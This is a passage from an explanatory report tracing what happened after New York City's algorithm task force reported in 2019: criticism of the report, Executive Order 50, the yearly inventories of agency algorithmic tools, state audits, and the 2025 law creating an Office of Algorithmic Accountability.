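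The law's question on archiving was only whether it was feasible to keep the systems and their data. The task force did not reach an answer, but listed the difficulties of deciding which parts to keep, for what purpose, in what form, for how long and at what cost. It did recommend keeping old versions of the reports that agencies published, but a description of a system is not enough to rerun a past decision.

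The shadow report proposes that agencies record every change to a system's code or model, along with the reasons for it and the related correspondence with the vendor. Agencies would tell the public how long they keep these records. Developers may retrain a model several times a day or once in a decade, so the current version may not be the one that made an old decision, and the records would help someone challenging that decision. But a record of changes is not a full archive, and the shadow report's answer does not estimate what a full archive would cost.

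### Specific duties and general ones

The task force gave several reasons for writing in general terms. Its recommendations had to suit both agencies that did very different work and tools that did not yet exist. Guidelines written for the technology of the time might be out of date within a year. Agencies also had to comply with existing law, and the task force did not want to overwhelm them with untested requirements. Some members thought too much detail would suggest more certainty than they had.

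These are fair reasons for not fixing a single test of bias or a permanent list of technical documents, but much weaker reasons for having no deadlines. A resident's need for a prompt answer does not change when an agency buys a new kind of model. Existing law did limit what agencies could do, but the report was addressed partly to the Council, which could change local law. The task force could also have left the guidelines to the Organizational Structure and recommended a date for them, so that the Council could check whether the date was met.

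Feasibility is harder to judge. Members had reviewed only four systems, so they had little evidence of what agencies could manage. The shadow report was written with even less access, and its answers to the six questions do not estimate how many requests agencies would receive or how many staff they would need. Five business days may be too short for some cases, but a specific proposal lets an agency object that it needs ten and explain why. It also lets a reader find a mistake, as with the four-fifths test.

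The shadow report shows that outsiders could give individual agencies specific advice without seeing inside their systems. Richardson and her contributors urged the Fire Department not to base staffing and deployment on response times calculated by a model, because they blamed models from the 1970s for widespread fires in the South Bronx and elsewhere. They recommended using evidence such as fire damage instead. They also asked the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice to publish an assessment of whether its redesigned pre-trial tool complied with the state's new bail law. The task force chose not to single out any type of system, so its report contains no comparable advice.

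### Advice for future task forces

The shadow report also draws lessons for other governments that set up such a body. The main one is that members should have the legal power to obtain information about every existing system, without special exemptions. They could then study a set that reflects the different ways in which systems affect people, rather than every system. The law could let members examine confidential material while forbidding them to release it.

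Richardson and her contributors also wanted a budget for independent experts, technical and legal assessments, and facilitators. A task force with its own technical staff would rely less on agencies to interpret their own systems. They wanted people from affected communities to be members, not just witnesses, and wanted those whose jobs didn't cover the work to receive pay or practical help, such as childcare during evening meetings. All 20 members of the New York task force served voluntarily alongside their other work, which is easier for a professor or an agency's lawyer than for someone from a small tenants' group.

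The last item is money to educate the public, including payments to charities that help do so. In New York, Harvard graduate students saw that nobody else was explaining automated decisions to residents, so they built a website to do it, without the city government's involvement.

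## How the report was received and what the city did next

### Reactions to the official report

The day after the task force reported, Meredith Whittaker said, "It's a waste, really," and called it "a sad precedent" in The Verge's *NYC’s algorithm task force was ‘a waste,’ member says* (2019). She also objected to the suggestion that the law's broad definition had been an obstacle. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes her statement that outside members had repeatedly argued for keeping the definition broad. They wanted a tool's purpose to help determine whether the definition covered it, so that even a spreadsheet could qualify.

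Laura Feyer, a city spokeswoman, replied that members had reviewed specific examples and that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations". If the mayor's office was right that 19 of the 20 members agreed, at least ten of the eleven outside members accepted the report. That counts against Whittaker's complaint, repeated in PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms*, that the report reflected only the city's view. But the consensus does little to answer the criticism that the report was vague, because the task force had chosen general wording to reach agreement.

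Albert Fox Cahn's Fast Company essay, *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, came out about a week after the official report. He compared the report to a college paper written the day before the deadline, and noted that the recommendations filled only eight of its 36 pages. More seriously, he accused the city of already having model cards for dozens of its systems and keeping them from task force members.

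In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, a city spokesman replied that Cahn had represented his employer at only three of several dozen meetings and other sessions, and had "completely misrepresented the facts of the process". The reply is a reason for caution about Cahn's account, especially of 2019, since he stopped attending that January. The spokesman did not deny in his reply that the cards existed, but Cahn did not explain how he knew about them. Cahn's complaint that members saw no real systems is better supported, because Stoyanovich and Barocas had told the Council the same thing in April.

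Stoyanovich was more hopeful than Whittaker or Cahn. She told PoliticsNY that the report was "significant progress", but that the city could have done more from the beginning to give members access. She said the task force's goal "was not to change policy immediately" but to advise, which is consistent with Local Law 49, since the law called only for recommendations. Yet she had warned in April about relying on hypothetical cases, which was close to what Whittaker and Cahn were now saying.

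Richardson worried about the effect elsewhere, telling CityLab, in an article Nextgov republished, that New York was setting a "dangerous precedent that the city doesn't need to do anything". A Vox article by Rebecca Heilweil, reposted in Low (2019), *New York City Can't Understand Its Own Black Box Algorithm*, similarly warned that others might be discouraged if a city with so large a budget could not do a decent job. There is little evidence of actual influence. Hector Dominguez, an official in Portland, Oregon, wrote to CityLab that his city was looking at what New York, San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle were doing. Portland had no inventory of its own systems at the time, and his remark does not show that it copied or avoided anything New York had done.

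### Executive Order 50

De Blasio acted on the main recommendation on the day the official report appeared. *Executive Order No. 50* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2019) created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, who would report to the director of the Mayor's Office of Operations. Stoyanovich called the order "a necessary step" towards making the recommendations concrete in the accompanying press release, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2019).

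Most of the officer's ten duties match what the task force wanted its proposed Organizational Structure to do. The officer had to write citywide policies, help agencies rank their tools by priority, collect reports from them, educate the public and run a website for comments and questions. The order was more specific than the task force about complaints, requiring a procedure for receiving and investigating claims that a tool had harmed someone and for advising the agency on what to do.

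The order does not mention archiving or tests for disproportionate impact, although the ranking had to take account of possible harm "to any individual or group".

Each agency had to "fully cooperate" with the officer and name a contact person, which gave the officer more authority than the task force had ever had. But the officer could not approve a tool, stop an agency from using it or penalise an agency that ignored the policies. The order barred disclosures that would break the law, interfere with an investigation or compromise public safety. Unlike Local Law 49, it did not list proprietary information as a separate exemption, though laws protecting trade secrets could still have applied.

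Two committees would advise the officer, one of them made up of senior city officials. The other would have seven members and had to hold at least one public meeting a year. The Council's speaker would appoint three of the seven, which gave the Council a say in appointments that it had not had with the task force.

Richardson thought the new post was far from adequate. According to AI Now Institute's *New York City couldn’t pry open its own black box algorithms*, she said the officer had neither the mandate nor the power to reveal which systems the city was using. This was too pessimistic, since the order required agencies to report their tools and the officer to publish "certain information" about them. She was right that the order let the officer decide how much to publish. A greater weakness was that the post was created by executive order, which any later mayor could revoke.

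### The first list of the city's tools

Thamkittikasem became acting officer while remaining director of Operations, the position to which the officer reported. Alex Foard later served as officer. The officer's staff published policies, a method for ranking tools, and the city's first public directory of its algorithmic tools, the NYC Mayor's Office of Operations' *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting*, which covered 2020.

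A tool counted only if it relied on complex data analysis, supported an agency's decisions and had a material effect on the public. For the first year, agencies reported only "Level 1" tools, which used artificial intelligence or machine learning or handled information identifying people. Nine of the 44 listed agencies and offices reported 16 tools in total.

Two of the 16 belonged to the Administration for Children's Services, which had a seat on the task force. One is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely each child in an active investigation is to have a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 18 months. An investigation's score is that of its highest-scoring child. The agency could give an extra quality review to about 3,000 of its 56,000 investigations a year, and it chose those with the highest scores. Neither the investigators nor the reviewers saw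 the scores.

The agency had used this model since May 2018, the month de Blasio announced the task force. At least seven of the 16 tools were in use before the task force reported. In 2020 the city published a few paragraphs describing each one, without source code or personal records. Privacy and security concerns did not prevent this, and the city could have given the task force the same descriptions in 2018.

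Agencies interpreted the criteria unevenly. The Department of Education included a calculation simple enough for a spreadsheet, which averages teachers' classroom observation scores using fixed weights for each component. The Department of Probation reported nothing, although Cynthia Conti-Cook had told the task force about the department's Canadian-built sentencing tool. The directory does not show whether the department had stopped using the tool or decided that it did not meet the criteria.

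### Koo's bill and the yearly reports

On 26 November 2019, one week after the official report, Peter Koo introduced Int. 1806, a bill to require every agency to list its automated decision systems each year. The Council passed an amended version on 15 December 2021. The new mayor, Eric Adams, returned it unsigned on 14 January 2022, and it took effect as Local Law 35 of 2022. The law restored a simpler form of the list of systems that the Council had dropped from Vacca's bill four years earlier.

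The City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* uses the term "algorithmic tool" instead of "automated decision system". It defines an algorithmic tool as technology "derived from machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics, or other similar methods" that agencies use in decisions materially affecting the public's rights, benefits or safety. It excludes basic tools such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, and tools that concern only internal matters such as ordering office supplies.

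The definition is close to the one Cahn says city officials pressed for on the task force. It excludes an employee adding up a column, but it may also exclude some simple tools with serious effects. It probably still covers a pre-trial points score if statisticians derived the points from past cases, because such a score comes from predictive analytics. It probably does not cover a score whose points officials chose themselves, even though that score has the same effect on the person waiting for a decision.

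For each tool, an agency must report:

- its name, its purpose and when the agency began using it
- the type of data it uses and where the data come from
- how the agency uses the results
- whether a company helped to build or run it, with the company's name "when feasible"

The law does not require agencies to report error rates, tests for bias or the number of complaints. Agencies must withhold anything whose disclosure would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation, and they do not have to say that they have withheld something. The city must send the compiled report to the mayor and the Council's speaker. It also publishes the report, though the law does not require it to.

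The number of tools reported has risen every year. City of New York's *2021 Algorithmic Tools Reporting*, the last list under de Blasio's system, included 21 tools. The first report under Local Law 35, for 2022, listed 31 from 11 agencies. The latest, NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 for 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported tools. The health department reported the most, with 17. The police reported three, the same as in 2020.

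Some of this growth comes from wider reporting. The early lists were limited to high-priority tools, and the latest includes two offices that had not taken part before. At an October 2024 Council hearing, recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024), Foard said that agencies' compliance had been 100 percent in all four years. The city relies on agencies to identify their own tools, so this figure can only mean that every agency replied. The Department of Probation again reported no tools for 2025, as did the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, whose pre-trial tool Conti-Cook had urged the task force to examine.

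The entries have improved. The child-abuse model's entry now explains that the agency trained the model on about 815,000 records from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, and later retrained it because the data had changed. The entry still gives no error rate or comparison between racial groups. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reported that an algorithm the agency uses to identify children at risk includes neighbourhood and family size, which are related to income. Readers cannot check this in the entry, which describes the model's data only as the agency's administrative records, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care.

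### The end of the officer's post and the state audit

Five days after returning Koo's bill, Adams abolished the position of algorithms officer. NYC Mayor's Office's *Executive Order 3* (2022) revoked de Blasio's order and merged the city's technology departments into an Office of Technology and Innovation. The new office took on the general task of guiding agencies and educating the public about algorithmic tools. The order did not keep the two advisory committees, the report due every two years or the required complaints procedure.

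Foard moved to the new office and told City & State (*New York City embarks on creating an AI strategy*, 2023) that it had more authority over agencies than he had had as algorithms officer. It did have more formal authority, because Adams's order gave it oversight of all the city's information technology. But when City & State asked for evidence, a spokesperson pointed to cybersecurity training and free internet for public housing residents, neither of which involves supervising algorithms. Foard also said that he had spent most of his early work as officer making existing tools public. A new director of artificial intelligence (AI) would handle principles for using them responsibly.

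The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, who audits local governments, reached a similar conclusion in February 2023. His auditors examined four agencies over the period from January 2019 to November 2022: the Administration for Children's Services, the police, the Department of Education and the Department of Buildings. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that they found New York lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Agencies had no standard rules for using AI responsibly, and the auditors found serious gaps in how agencies assessed its risks. The officer's planned guidelines and complaints process were unfinished when Adams ended the post, and his administration had not completed them.

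That October the Adams administration published an AI Action Plan. The plan contained 37 actions, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). A spokesperson told City & State in November 2025 that the office had "addressed" 35 of them, but it was unclear how many the office had finished. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who by then chaired the Council's technology committee, called the plan "words on a page". The office disagreed, citing its expert panel, public listening sessions and preliminary guidance on the use of AI.

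### The laws of 2025 and the position in 2026

On 25 November 2025 the Council passed three oversight bills, known together as the GUARD Act. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) records a vote of 48–0 for the main one, which creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess a tool's risks before an agency uses it, and take corrective action where necessary. It must also run a public website for comments and questions and set up a complaints procedure. De Blasio had given his algorithms officer very similar duties on comments and complaints in 2019, but the new duties are in a local law, which a mayor cannot revoke by executive order.

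Of the other two bills, one requires the new office to set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public, and the other requires it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). The yearly reports under Local Law 35 will also move to the new office (New York City Council, 2025).

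Civil liberties groups had wanted the bills to do more. At the October 2024 hearing, Daniel Schwarz of the NYCLU opposed earlier versions of all three, saying they lacked clear requirements and covered too little (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz, Privacy and Technology Strategist*, 2024). A year later, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the Council that the legislation did not specify what the standards should be or what an audit should check. The task force had also left those questions to a future office. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, worried instead about whether the office could review tools quickly enough for agencies and allow them to test low-risk ones.

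The administration had to create the office by June 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported in August that City Hall had budgeted for six posts and said the work was moving ahead, but had announced nothing further. Until the new office is running, the Office of Technology and Innovation remains responsible. Lisa Gelobter heads that office, and the NYC Mayor's Office announced her appointment in *Mayor Mamdani Announces Key Appointments to Three City Agencies* (2026). Under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, her office had issued no new guidance of its own on how agencies should use AI.

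DiNapoli's office published a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only "partially implemented" all three recommendations from 2023. The city had agreed on definitions of AI, set up a citywide steering committee and begun assessing risks. Some of those assessments were voluntary. It still had no complete inventory, no formal process for public concerns and no requirements for approving a tool. It also had not finished setting rules for checking accuracy and bias. The Office of Technology and Innovation said it was reviewing the findings and pointed to the record number of tools in its latest report.

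### What became of the recommendations

The table sets the task force's main recommendations against the city's arrangements in late August 2026.

| Recommendation | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A central body to guide agencies | In force: the Office of Technology and Innovation does this until the new office takes over |
| Regular agency reports, which the city publishes | In force under Local Law 35, with no test results required |
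| Public education | Partly in force: the city held four library sessions in Queens in 2025, with 10 to 30 people at each, and planned more in other boroughs |
| Ranking systems by priority | Partly in force: Local Law 35 has no priority levels, and some risk assessments are voluntary |
| A portal for residents' questions | Not yet in force: the new office must create one |
| Tests for disproportionate impact | Not yet in force as a citywide rule: the new office must set standards |
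| A prompt plan to correct an unjustified impact | Not yet in force: the new office will have power to take corrective action |

The city appears to have dropped two of the subjects that the task force left for later study. Neither Executive Order 50 nor Local Law 35 deals with archiving the systems themselves or contract terms that let companies keep information secret. The standards for buying AI could still cover those terms.

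The law creating the new office will let residents submit questions or complaints about the software that agencies use. But the law's official summary does not mention a right to an explanation of an individual decision, such as why the software gave a low score to someone who was refused a benefit.
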